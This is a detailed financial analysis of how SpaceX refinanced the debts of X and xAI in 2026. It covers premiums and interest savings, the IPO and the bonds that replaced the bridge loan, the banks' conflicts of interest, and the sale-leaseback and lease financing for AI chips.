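The premiums were the part of the loss that SpaceX paid in cash, but its figures for them differ slightly. The premiums on the individual debts add up to $1,164 million, compared with $1,163 million in the note to its 2025 accounts and $1,153 million in its cash-flow statement. The cash-flow figure fits the loss best because it leaves $373 million of old costs, about what should have remained of the $390 million after two more months of normal write-downs. SpaceX does not explain the $11 million gap between the highest and lowest figures, which is too small to affect any conclusion here.

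X may not have paid all the costs of its old debt yet. After repaying the B-3 loan, SpaceX still listed the loan's $51 million arrangement fee as due in February 2027. If the write-off included part of that fee, SpaceX recorded the expense almost a year before the payment was due.

The $1,526 million was more than a third of SpaceX's $4,276 million net loss for the first quarter of 2026. It does not appear in SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest and losses on repaying debt.

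### How much interest SpaceX saved

With SOFR at 3.7 percent, the old debts would have cost about $1.84 billion a year.

| Debt | Interest rate | Interest per year ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X's B-1 loan | 10.20% | 663 |
| X's B-3 loan | 9.50% | 567 |
| xAI's fixed-rate loan | 12.50% | 124 |
| xAI's floating-rate loan | 10.95% | 109 |
| xAI's notes | 12.50% | 375 |
| Total | | 1,838 |

The $20 billion bridge loan had a 4.58 percent interest rate, or $916 million a year in interest. The refinancing therefore saved about $922 million a year, which agrees with The Next Web's report that it cut the interest bill roughly in half, to around $900 million.

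That report did not include the premiums. If SpaceX had kept the bridge loan for a full year, it would have paid $916 million in interest and $1.164 billion in premiums, a total of $2.08 billion. Keeping the old debts for that year would have cost $1.84 billion. The refinancing saved money only from the second year onward.

In another respect, the comparison understates SpaceX's saving, because the bridge loan was larger than the repayment required. Interest at 4.58 percent on the $18,624 million of principal and premiums is $853 million a year, which raises the saving to $985 million. SpaceX also paid interest on the remaining $1.4 billion, but it could use most of that money for other things.

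SpaceX's accounts give higher "effective" rates for some of the old debts, including 12.40 percent for the B-1 loan. Those rates include the old fees and discounts, spread over the life of each loan. Repaying early could not recover those fees and discounts, so they are not part of the saving.

The saving was also hard to see in SpaceX's results at first. Its interest expense rose from $447 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $664 million in the first quarter of 2026. The old debts were still outstanding for two months of the 2026 quarter, and xAI had taken on a lot of other financing for its computing equipment.

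### How long the saving took to cover the premiums

At a saving of $985 million a year, the $1,164 million of premiums would be recovered in about 14 months, or about 15 months if the full $20 billion is counted as the new debt. The bridge loan's first extra fee, $25 million after a year, would add around ten days.

These averages hide large differences between the debts.

| Debt | Interest saved per year at 4.58% ($ million) | Premium ($ million) | Payback time |
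| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X's B-1 loan | 366 | 0 | immediate |
| X's B-3 loan | 294 | 425 | 17 months |
| xAI's two term loans | 142 | 221 | 19 months |
| xAI's notes | 238 | 518 | 26 months |

(The savings in this table add up to slightly more than $985 million because they leave out the interest on the money SpaceX borrowed to pay the premiums.)

The savings from repaying the notes early took the longest to cover the cost, even though the notes, along with xAI's fixed-rate loan, had the highest interest rate. The notes carried a make-whole premium, which gives lenders most of the interest they would otherwise lose.

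Tax makes little difference to these estimates for now. Companies can usually deduct interest and premiums from taxable profit, but SpaceX was losing money and paid only $8 million in income tax in the first quarter of 2026.

#### If interest rates change

The refinancing made SpaceX more exposed to rising interest rates for as long as it kept the bridge loan, because the whole loan had a floating rate and only $7.5 billion of the old debt did. If SOFR rose by one percentage point, the old debts would cost $75 million more a year, while $18.6 billion of bridge borrowing would cost $186 million more. SpaceX's saving would therefore shrink by $111 million a year.

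The bonds that SpaceX priced in June 2026 are a better guide to the cost over several years than the bridge loan. They pay an average of about 5.86 percent, and the five-year bonds pay 5.35 percent. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* attributes the company's access to this market to its investment-grade rating.

The table applies each new rate to the $18,624 million that SpaceX needed for the repayment.

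| New borrowing | Old interest per year ($ million) | New interest per year ($ million) | Saving per year ($ million) | Payback time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge loan, SOFR at 2.7% | 1,763 | 667 | 1,096 | 13 months |
| Bridge loan, SOFR at 3.7% | 1,838 | 853 | 985 | 14 months |
| Bridge loan, SOFR at 4.7% | 1,913 | 1,039 | 874 | 16 months |
| Five-year bonds at 5.35% | 1,838 | 996 | 842 | 17 months |
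| Average of all the bonds, 5.86% | 1,838 | 1,090 | 748 | 19 months |

SpaceX saves about $750 million a year, even at the average bond rate. The saving on the bridge loan would have disappeared only if SOFR had risen above 12 percent.

The five-year bonds are closest in maturity to the old debts, which had between three and a half and four and a half years left. The average rate also includes 20-year and 30-year bonds that pay more than 6.5 percent. SpaceX pays a higher rate on those to keep the money for decades, which X's and xAI's lenders had never offered.

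SpaceX borrowed $7.5 billion more than the old principal, and it can spend much of that extra money elsewhere. Comparing the total interest bills therefore understates what it saved by repaying the old debts. Interest on the full $25 billion of bonds is about $1.46 billion a year, only $375 million less than on the old debts, and at that rate the premiums would take more than three years to recover.

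Replacing the bridge loan with bonds also reversed SpaceX's exposure to interest rates. If SOFR rises, the refinancing will look better in hindsight, because the B-1 loan and xAI's floating-rate loan would have become more expensive, while the bonds have fixed rates.

SpaceX paid the bridge loan's lower rate for almost four months before the bonds were due to settle on 26 June. If it repaid the bridge loan that day and SOFR stayed near 3.7 percent, it would have recovered a little over half of the $1,164 million in premiums by early December 2026. Savings at the average bond rate would cover the rest around August 2027.

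### Would waiting until July 2027 have been cheaper?

A payback time compares repaying early only with keeping the old debts, but SpaceX could also have repaid them later, at lower premiums. The obvious date was 15 July 2027, when the price of the notes would probably have fallen to 106.25 percent and the premium to $187.5 million.

By then the premium on the B-3 loan would have dropped to 4.75 percent, or $283 million. The premium on xAI's two term loans would have been between $20 million and $60 million, depending on what SpaceX's summary of their terms means. Altogether, waiting would have cut the premiums from $1,164 million to about $500 million. But SpaceX would have paid the old interest rates for another 16 months.

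| Debt | Extra interest from waiting ($ million) | Saved on premiums by waiting ($ million) | Net benefit of repaying in March 2026 ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X's B-1 loan | 501 | 0 | 501 |
| X's B-3 loan | 402 | 169 | 233 |
| xAI's two term loans | 195 | 175 to 215 | −20 to 20 |
| xAI's notes | 324 | 363 | −39 |
| Total | 1,422 | 707 to 747 | 675 to 715 |

The savings on premiums include the interest that SpaceX would have avoided by not borrowing to pay them in March 2026. The table assumes that SpaceX could have borrowed at 4.58 percent throughout, including in July 2027. If it had paid 5.35 percent from the start, the total benefit of repaying early would fall to about $500 million.

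Repaying everything in March was therefore about $700 million cheaper than repaying everything in July 2027, but all of the savings came from X's loans. The timing made almost no difference for xAI's two term loans, and waiting would have been about $39 million cheaper for the notes.

That small loss on the notes follows from the make-whole formula. The premium left the lenders as well off as if SpaceX had waited, provided they could earn about 3.9 percent on their money. SpaceX was in effect paying the interest up to July 2027 in advance, and the discount it received for doing so was smaller than the cost of borrowing the money at 4.58 percent.

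SpaceX would have paid nearly all of the $518 million premium anyway, as interest and a smaller premium, unless it had kept the notes well beyond July 2027. Clearing the notes in March therefore cost about $39 million extra, a modest sum for meeting the banks' condition that SpaceX repay the notes and release the liens securing them.

Waiting only until the premium on the B-3 loan dropped in October 2026 would not have helped either. SpaceX would have saved $142 million on the premium and about $13 million in interest on the money borrowed to pay it, but the old rate would have cost it another $192 million in the meantime.

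## The stock listing and the bonds that replaced the bridge loan

SpaceX priced its shares at $135 on 11 June 2026, and they began trading the next day. It sold 555.6 million shares for $75 billion, more than double the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, 41 percent more than in the February merger. By SpaceX's count, the new investors supplied 48 percent of all the money shareholders had ever paid in and received 4.2 percent of the shares.

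The shares rose 19 percent on the first day, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). They had fallen to $125.33 by the close on 4 August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and to $108.27 by the close the next day. The fall did not reduce the money SpaceX had raised, because it had already sold its shares at $135.

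Reports of the total differ because the underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors, had an option to buy another 83.3 million shares. They used it in full, which brought the sale to $86.25 billion. SpaceX (2026) described its proceeds as $85.7 billion "gross" when the sale closed on 15 June. That must be the net figure, after fees and costs, as SpaceX later described it.

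### Was the money already owed to the banks?

In its prospectus, SpaceX said it would spend the money from the listing on AI computing, rockets, launch sites and satellites, with anything left over going to general corporate purposes. It did not mention the bridge loan in that passage. A table two pages later shows SpaceX's estimated finances after the listing, with about $74.4 billion more in cash and the bridge loan still at $20 billion.

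More than 50 pages later, SpaceX said it would have to repay the loan within six months of the listing. Critics drew attention to this. *SpaceX IPO Windfall Already Earmarked As $20 Billion Bridge Loan Looms* (Scott, 2026) argued that a significant part of the money was "already spoken for" and asked how much would be available for SpaceX's business. The loan equaled 27 percent of the $74.4 billion.

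The two parts of the prospectus are compatible, because SpaceX could repay the banks with money from somewhere else. Scott's argument fairly described what would happen if it found no other source by mid-December. SpaceX would then have had to pay the banks out of its own cash, most of which had just come from new shareholders.

But on 19 June, the day Scott's article appeared, The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX was already arranging to refinance the loan by selling bonds.

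### The first SpaceX bonds

SpaceX announced the sale on Monday 22 June in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) and set the terms the next day. It originally wanted $20 billion, according to Quartz (2026), but investors ordered enough for it to raise $25 billion. It sold five bonds, each due on 15 July of its final year (SpaceX, 2026).

| Repayment year | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Interest per year ($ million) |
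| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 7.0 | 5.350% | 374.5 |
| 2033 | 6.0 | 5.650% | 339.0 |
| 2036 | 6.0 | 5.875% | 352.5 |
| 2046 | 2.5 | 6.600% | 165.0 |
| 2056 | 3.5 | 6.650% | 232.8 |
| Total | 25.0 | 5.855% on average | 1,463.8 |

The bonds are unsecured and rank equally with SpaceX's other unsecured debts. SpaceX sold them under Rule 144A, which lets a company sell to large institutions without first registering the bonds with the SEC. Ordinary Americans who had bought shares in the listing could not buy the bonds.

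#### The credit ratings

All three major rating agencies put SpaceX in the BBB tier, the lowest tier of investment grade. Fitch rated it BBB+ and Moody's rated it Baa1, the equivalent grade, according to Jain (2026), *SPCX Launches Bond Offering To Repay Existing Loans*. SpaceX would have to fall three steps from those ratings to reach junk status.

The interest rate on the bridge loan had suggested a slightly higher rating, A- or better. The banks may have used a higher private rating, or SOFR may have been closer to 3.6 than 3.7 percent at the end of March.

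Fitch and Moody's both cited SpaceX's dominance in rocket launches, its recurring revenue from Starlink and its ready access to cash, which came largely from the listing. SpaceX had $100.8 billion of cash on 19 June, compared with $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of March. The new shareholders' money therefore helped SpaceX to borrow, whether or not any of it went to the banks.

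S&P, the third agency, expected SpaceX to keep using up cash through 2030, and much faster in 2027 than in 2026, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article. Such a company can still be investment grade because a rating measures how likely a borrower is to default, and a company with $100 billion in the bank can lose money for a long time before it misses a payment. The agencies also noted that SpaceX could cut its investments to protect its ratings.

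SpaceX's second-quarter results, published in August (SpaceX, 2026), support both views. Its adjusted EBITDA was $3.5 billion, 5.6 times its interest expense. But its operations brought in only about $2.4 billion of cash, and its capital spending was $18.4 billion. At that pace, the $100 billion of cash and securities it held at the end of June would last a little over six quarters.

#### What investors charged

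Investors judge a corporate bond by its spread, the extra interest it pays over a US government bond of similar length. SpaceX's ten-year bond had a spread of 1.4 percentage points, about 0.4 points more than the average for companies in the BBB tier. Quartz put SpaceX's spread about half a point above that of ten-year bonds from Intel, a chipmaker with a similar rating. On $6 billion of bonds, an extra 0.4 points costs SpaceX $24 million a year.

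The banks first offered SpaceX's ten-year bond at a spread of about 1.65 points, then lowered it as orders came in, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026). ccstartup's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (2026) reported that they also cut the spread on the 30-year bond by about a quarter of a point, to 1.75 points. Total orders peaked at almost $90 billion and then fell to $73 billion, probably because some investors did not want the bonds at the lower rates. If the banks made the same quarter-point cut on all five bonds, SpaceX saved about $63 million a year in interest.

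The final orders were 2.9 times the amount on sale, while investment-grade deals in 2026 had averaged about four times. xAI's debt sale a year earlier had also attracted fewer orders than usual for its type, but xAI had to raise the interest rates it offered to complete it.

Demand was strongest for the bonds due in 2031. Lenders had good reason to prefer these bonds, because lenders do not share in the profits if SpaceX's more ambitious projects succeed, and the longer they lend, the more time those projects have to fail. Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management told Bloomberg, "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't". According to Outlook Business, Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management thought much depended on whether the AI business could support itself before SpaceX ran out of shareholders' money. Investors also expected SpaceX to borrow billions more in the next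 few years, so they had less reason to hurry to buy.

By late Thursday 25 June, two days after the bonds were priced, investors had lost about $305 million on them relative to government bonds, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). That is 1.2 percent of the $25 billion issue, roughly the loss that would result if the spreads on all five bonds rose by a sixth of a percentage point.

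The fall cost SpaceX nothing directly, because its interest rates were already fixed. But it suggests that investors thought those rates were slightly too low, and that SpaceX would have had to pay more on new bonds. Some of the fall may have had little to do with SpaceX. The chipmaker Nvidia had sold $25 billion of bonds the week before, and most of those had weakened too.

### When SpaceX repaid the bridge loan

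SpaceX received the bond money on Friday 26 June. The bridge loan agreement required it to pass the proceeds on to the banks within three business days, by Wednesday 1 July.

SpaceX's balance sheet shows that it repaid the loan before then. On 30 June it had $39.4 billion of debt and finance leases, of which the new bonds made up about $25 billion. The remaining $14.4 billion is too small to include the $20 billion loan, so SpaceX must have repaid the banks between 26 and 30 June. The Primer Desk (2026), a research website that reviewed SpaceX's quarterly report, also found that the bond proceeds had repaid the loan in full.

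SpaceX borrowed $25 billion and repaid $20 billion, which left it with about $5 billion more in cash, before fees. It did not need the shareholders' money for the repayment, so all $85.7 billion from the listing remained available for other uses.

Scott was therefore wrong about where the money would go, but had a stronger case in complaining that the refinancing had passed the old debts of X and xAI on to SpaceX's new shareholders. SpaceX now owed $25 billion to bondholders, and its shareholders would bear the cost of the interest.

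SpaceX could have avoided much of that interest by repaying the banks from its cash. If it earned 3.7 percent on its cash and paid 5.855 percent on the bonds, holding $20 billion that it was not yet using cost about $430 million a year. But SpaceX was spending so quickly that it would probably have needed to raise the $20 billion again within a year or two, perhaps on worse terms.

### What the higher interest rate buys

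The bonds cost more than the bridge loan but much less than the debts that the bridge loan had repaid.

| Debt | Average interest rate | Average time to repayment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five old debts, in March 2026 | 10.5% | 3.8 years |
| Bridge loan, in March 2026 | 4.58% | 1.5 years, or 2 years with extensions |
| Bonds, in June 2026 | 5.855% | 11.7 years |

Replacing $20 billion of bridge loan with bonds added about 1.3 percentage points, or $255 million a year, to SpaceX's interest bill.

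Much of that increase came from a higher benchmark rate rather than from SpaceX's own finances. The ten-year bond paid 5.875 percent with a spread of 1.4 points, so the US government was paying about 4.5 percent to borrow for ten years, about 0.8 points more than SOFR. The other 0.5 points of the increase came from investors charging a wider margin than the banks had, for a much longer commitment.

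In exchange, SpaceX gained years to repay the money. It would have had to repay the $20 billion bridge loan by mid-December 2026. With the bonds, it owes only interest until July 2031, when $7 billion falls due, and it never has to repay more than that in a single year. The first repayment comes after the period in which S&P expects SpaceX to be using up cash. SpaceX has not said it chose the dates for this reason, but they suit a company that expects to spend heavily for the rest of the decade.

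A company that relies on short-term loans has to replace each one in whatever market conditions exist when it comes due, as Twitter's banks found after the 2022 buyout.

SpaceX could have kept the cheaper loan until December and sold the bonds then. Waiting would have saved at most about $120 million of interest, but SpaceX would have had to accept whatever rates the market offered as the deadline approached. The fall in its shares over the summer suggests that investors might have demanded higher rates by then, although share prices are only a rough guide to what bond buyers will accept.

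### The banks that lent the money and sold the securities

The five banks that had arranged the bridge loan in March also led the share sale in June and ran the bond sale less than two weeks later. More than 20 banks took part in the share sale, including five of the seven that had financed Musk's purchase of Twitter: Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Barclays, Mizuho and Société Générale.

| Work | What SpaceX paid |
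| --- | --- |
| Bridge loan | about $22 million up front and $295 million in interest |
| Share sale | $575 million in commissions and other costs |
| Bond sale | a fee that SpaceX's announcements do not give |

The interest figure assumes that SpaceX owed the full $20 billion from 2 March to 26 June at 4.58 percent. The banks' margin over SOFR made up only about $60 million of the interest.

The share sale was worth far more to the banks than the bridge loan. The Primer Desk calculated that the $575 million was 0.67 percent of the money raised, about a tenth of the usual percentage for a stock-market listing. That sum includes costs such as legal fees, and the banks had to share the rest, but it was still more than nine times the margin on the bridge loan. This fits the idea that the banks lent cheaply to win the listing, though they might have offered similar terms to any large company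 about to raise $75 billion.

US law generally forbids banks from making a loan conditional on the customer hiring their securities business. The law does not stop a company from favouring banks that have lent to it on good terms, so the two sides can have an unwritten understanding.

#### What the banks had to disclose

A bank that sells a company's shares is supposed to help investors judge what they are worth. If the company will use the money to repay a loan from the bank, the bank has its own reason to want the sale to succeed. Under the rules of FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, an underwriter has a conflict of interest if the company intends to use at least 5 percent of the net proceeds of a public offering to repay loans from that underwriter or its affiliates. The prospectus must then disclose the conflict prominently, and in some cases an independent underwriter must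 help prepare the prospectus.

Five percent of the $74.4 billion that SpaceX expected from the listing was $3.7 billion. If the five banks had each kept an equal share of the bridge loan, each was owed $4 billion, so a stated plan to repay the loan from the listing could have put all five over the limit. They were free to pass parts of the loan to other lenders, so their actual shares may have been smaller. SpaceX said instead that it would spend the money on growth. Since the rule depends on how the company intends to use the money, the duty to repay an equal amount within six months probably did not count toward the limit.

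SEC rules are broader in that they require a prospectus to identify any underwriter that has a material relationship with the company, and to explain that relationship, however the company plans to use the money. SpaceX's prospectus gives the amount, interest, fees and duty to repay in its description of the bridge loan, but there it calls the banks only "a syndicate of lenders". The excerpts that Reuters saw in April did not identify them either. Investors could find the arranging banks' names in the loan agreement.

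The conflict was more direct in the bond sale, because SpaceX told investors from the start that it would use their money to repay the bridge loan. About 80 percent of what they paid went to the bridge lenders, and the banks that had arranged that loan sold the bonds. FINRA's rule did not apply because it exempts sales under Rule 144A, on the theory that large institutions can protect themselves.

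The banks had little need to push bad bonds on anyone, so the conflict probably doesn't explain the $305 million that those investors lost in the first two days. By 19 June SpaceX had five times as much cash as it owed on the bridge loan, so the banks could expect to be repaid even if the bond sale failed. They had more at stake in the share sale, because until then SpaceX had little more cash than it owed them.

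## The debt that remained and the borrowing since

SpaceX owed more after repaying the $17.5 billion than before. SpaceX puts the group's debt principal at $29.132 billion on 31 March 2026, up from $22.049 billion at the end of 2025. By 30 September it was $38.006 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026).

| Principal ($ million) | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
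| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five old debts of X and xAI | 17,460 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge loan | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| June bonds | 0 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Other debt | 4,589 | 9,132 | 13,006 |
| Total | 22,049 | 29,132 | 38,006 |

The "other debt" is each total minus the rows above it. Up to March, about $9.0 billion of it was for computing equipment that xAI had sold and rented back.

Total debt rose by $7.1 billion in the first quarter. The refinancing added $2.5 billion because the bridge loan was larger than the debts it replaced. Most of the rest came from an equipment sale in January, before SpaceX owned xAI.

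With that equipment included, the group owed about $26.6 billion on 1 March and about $29.1 billion after the refinancing. The $20.07 billion that Reuters reported in April must exclude the equipment.

The Information's *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* puts the company's debt at the end of 2025 about $1 billion above its principal, probably because the figure includes finance leases.

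### The chips that xAI sold and rented back

A company that owns expensive equipment can raise cash by selling it and renting it back. Suppose the bakery sells its ovens to an investment fund for $10 million and rents them back for five years at $2.64 million a year. It keeps using the ovens and pays $13.2 million in total, the same as it would have paid on a five-year, $10 million loan at 10 percent.

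xAI did this twice, in November 2025 and January 2026, and the group recorded about $4.5 billion of debt each time. The buyer was a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that also bought xAI shares in January. The fund owns the chips, and a subsidiary of xAI rents them.

Valor's fund borrowed much of the purchase money. When Bloomberg described the plan in October 2025, it named Apollo and Diameter, which had both bought debt of X and xAI, among the lenders. Apollo announced in January 2026 that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for $5.4 billion of equipment. That left about $1.9 billion for the fund's own investors, who included Nvidia. Nvidia was therefore helping to pay for chips that it had made. (The $5.4 billion does not match either of the amounts that SpaceX recorded, so the purchase may have included equipment that xAI had never owned.)

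The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays for insurance, maintenance and taxes as well as rent. Valor's fund uses the rent to pay its lenders. If xAI stopped paying, the fund could take back the chips and rent or sell them to someone else, but it would probably get much less for them after a few years.

The fund's lenders therefore depend mainly on xAI's promise to pay. In deals like this, the equipment's owner normally wants the tenant's parent, here xAI, to guarantee the rent. SpaceX probably gave no guarantee. It did not own xAI when xAI made the sales, and its banks later allowed subsidiaries to borrow for AI chips only if those lenders generally could not pursue SpaceX for repayment.

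#### Why accountants call the sale "failed"

Valor's fund legally bought the equipment. The word "failed" refers only to how xAI has to record the deal.

Under American accounting rules, a company can record a sale only if the buyer gains control of the asset. The buyer generally doesn't gain control if the seller rents the equipment back for most of its remaining useful life, or if the rent is worth nearly as much as the equipment. A right to buy the equipment back usually has the same effect, unless the price is its market value when the right is used and similar equipment is easy to find. AI chips lose value so quickly that a lease of around five years could be long enough on its own to rule out a sale.

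The seller then has to treat the deal as a loan. In the example, the bakery keeps the ovens on its balance sheet and records a $10 million debt to the fund. Of the first year's rent, $1 million counts as interest and $1.64 million as repayment, so the bakery owes $8.36 million at the end of the year.

It is less clear how quickly xAI's equipment debt will shrink. SpaceX said in June that the group had no principal to repay before 28 August 2027. Either xAI's early rent covers only interest, or SpaceX does not count rent as a repayment of principal.

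#### Valor's place on both sides

Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder and chief executive, is a director of SpaceX. Valor owned the chips that xAI rented, so when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Gracias had a role on both sides of the lease. Higher rent benefits Valor's investors at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders.

SpaceX's accounts allow a rough check on whether xAI is overpaying. The group's interest expense was $664 million in the first quarter of 2026. The five old debts would have accounted for about $335 million in January and February, including the write-down of old fees. The bridge loan would have added about $75 million in March. That leaves around $255 million for the equipment and the finance leases, which together came to about $10.2 billion. This implies an interest rate of about 10 percent a year, or slightly more because the second sale took place during the quarter.

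xAI paid 12.5 percent on its notes in June 2025, so a rate of about 10 percent does not suggest that Valor got an unusually good deal. But it is about twice what SpaceX paid on the bridge loan. At that rate, the equipment costs around $900 million a year in interest, nearly as much as SpaceX saved by refinancing the five old debts.

SpaceX could in theory have refinanced the equipment leases as well, but ending such a lease early usually means paying most of the remaining rent, which would have used up much of the saving. SpaceX's banks had also agreed to let this debt stay, so unlike xAI's notes, it did not have to be repaid by a deadline.

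### What SpaceX owed and spent by September 2026

SpaceX's other debt grew by another $3.9 billion between March and September. Most of the increase seems to have come by the end of June, when debt and finance leases totaled roughly $39.3 billion, according to XTB, about $14 billion more than the new bonds. The most likely explanation is more equipment financing, since SpaceX was spending most of its investment budget on AI.

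Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, Fortune (2026) and EconoTimes report how quickly that spending grew.

| Period | Capital spending ($ billion) | Part spent on AI ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 20.7 | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 19.6 | 16.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 35 to 40 | |

SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, has forecast that the company will spend between $83 billion and $88 billion in 2026, about four times as much as in 2025. AI accounted for 83 percent of spending in the first nine months. The $17.5 billion that SpaceX repaid in March was less than its capital spending in the third quarter alone.

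According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), SpaceX's revenue had also grown by then, to $14.6 billion in the third quarter from $5.6 billion a year earlier, and its net income was $4.4 billion. Capital spending still exceeded revenue by $5 billion.

SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, compared with the $100 billion of cash and securities it reported at the end of June. It probably did not spend the whole difference, because capital spending explains less than half of it and the business was profitable. SpaceX may have moved some of the cash into securities.

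The bonds cost $366 million a quarter in interest. If the other $13.0 billion of debt costs between 10 and 12 percent a year, SpaceX's total interest for the third quarter was about $700 million to $750 million. That is more than the $664 million it recorded in the first quarter, when the old debts of X and xAI were outstanding for two months. But it is about 5 percent of revenue, down from about 14 percent in the first quarter.

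SpaceX can also borrow at short notice. The merger had put the company's $1.5 billion credit line in default, but in May SpaceX had its banks increase the line to $5 billion and extend it to May 2031.

#### Payments that the debt total leaves out

SpaceX's debt total excludes most of its lease payments. At the end of March, the company had committed to at least $5.8 billion in lease payments, with about $1 billion due before the end of the year.

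SpaceX is also paying the interest on debt owed by EchoStar, a satellite company. In September 2025 SpaceX agreed to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar, and in November it expanded the deal, bringing the total to about $19.6 billion. It will pay $11.1 billion in shares and up to $8.5 billion in cash or by paying off EchoStar's debts. The spectrum went into a trust on 22 May 2026, and SpaceX expects to receive it in November 2027.

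Until then, SpaceX gives money to the trust to pay interest on EchoStar's debt. It expects to pay $1,241 million in 2026 and $828 million in 2027. These payments are formally loans, but SpaceX plans to forgive them every six months and records them as part of the price of the spectrum. The 2026 payments are more than a full year's saving from the March refinancing.

### The financing for chips due in 2027

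On 25 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "closed $40B of debt for GPUs", the graphics chips that run AI systems. He said the chips would arrive in the first half of 2027, but did not name the lenders or the interest rate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt to buy AI chips*).

The Financial Times had already reported on 6 October that Apollo would lead a $40 billion financing for Nvidia chips, as KSL's *SpaceX seeks $40 billion financing led by Apollo to buy Nvidia chips* relayed. SpaceX confirmed the main point soon after Musk's post, announcing a $40 billion "master finance lease" with an entity that Apollo manages, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease* (2026).

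SpaceX had therefore agreed to rent chips, and someone else would borrow the money to buy them. That borrowing was also unfinished when Musk said it had closed. On 18 November, EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026) still called the deal a proposal, and Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced the pricing of the notes only on 20 November. SpaceX's third-quarter report gives no details of the debt, because the quarter ended before the deal.

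#### Who borrows and who pays

The most detailed account of the final deal is *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Saturn Funding Trust, which Apollo manages, sells notes to investors, uses the money to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, and rents them to SpaceX. Each delivery has its own lease of about 60 to 63 months, and the first lease should start in the first half of 2027.

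The trust's investors have two main protections. The trust is "bankruptcy-remote", so its chips should stay out of reach of SpaceX's other creditors if SpaceX fails. The leases also have a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which obliges SpaceX to pay rent whatever happens, even if the chips break or it no longer needs them. The rating agency KBRA says the quarterly rent should be enough to repay all the debt.

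Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) names BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts advised by KKR as anchor investors, which commit large sums before a sale to encourage others to invest. Strong demand allowed the trust to raise about $44 billion.

About $32 billion of that came from three sets of bonds. The largest set, totaling $25.2 billion, yields 8.259 percent, and a $4.37 billion set due in 2031 yields 7.666 percent. The makeup of the remaining $12 billion or so is less clear, because Reuters mentions senior and subordinated notes, while Cailian Press (财联社) says the package also includes bank loans.

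If SpaceX pays off the whole $44 billion in equal amounts over five years at about 8.2 percent, the rent will be about $2.7 billion a quarter. On the $40 billion in SpaceX's original announcement, it would be about $2.5 billion a quarter. Either way, SpaceX would pay $10 billion to $11 billion a year, about seven times the interest on its June bonds.

The June bonds had spared SpaceX from large repayments until 2031. The chip leases remove much of that relief by committing the company to repay tens of billions of dollars starting in 2027, during the years when S&P expects it to be using up cash.

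#### What "callable" means here

Musk said the debt was "primarily callable", meaning the borrower can repay most of it early. If interest rates fell or investors came to see SpaceX as a safer borrower, the trust could refinance at a lower rate and, depending on the leases, charge SpaceX less rent.

The value of this right depends on its price, which Musk did not state. Such prices can be high, as was the case for xAI's notes.

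#### Will the debt appear in SpaceX's accounts?

According to 财联社, the structure is meant to keep the trust's borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and help SpaceX keep its investment-grade rating. The notes can stay out of SpaceX's debt total because the trust owes them. But under American accounting rules, a company must record a long lease as a liability once it can use the equipment. As the chips arrive in 2027, SpaceX should have to add a liability close to the value of its promised rent, probably under finance leases.

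SpaceX's banks will probably count it as well. They limit debt, after subtracting 85 percent of cash, to 3.75 times EBITDA, and since the listing SpaceX has had to include its leases in full. Adding $44 billion to September's debt gives $82 billion. With $51.3 billion of cash, SpaceX would need about $10.2 billion of annual EBITDA to stay within the limit. Its adjusted EBITDA in the second quarter was $3.5 billion, or $14 billion a year at that pace, so it would have some room.

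That room depends on how much cash SpaceX keeps. If its cash fell to $20 billion, it would need $17.3 billion of EBITDA. Its cash could fall that far because Musk said the chip financing was "not a major factor this quarter", so SpaceX must find most of the $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter elsewhere. But SpaceX's earnings are growing quickly, and the banks define EBITDA differently than it does.

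### Musk's warning about smaller AI firms

Musk announced the financing in a reply to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had warned that financing problems and delays in building data centers could leave AI chips idle in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. Musk agreed, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centers. He expected most of the 200 or more "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to fail or merge.

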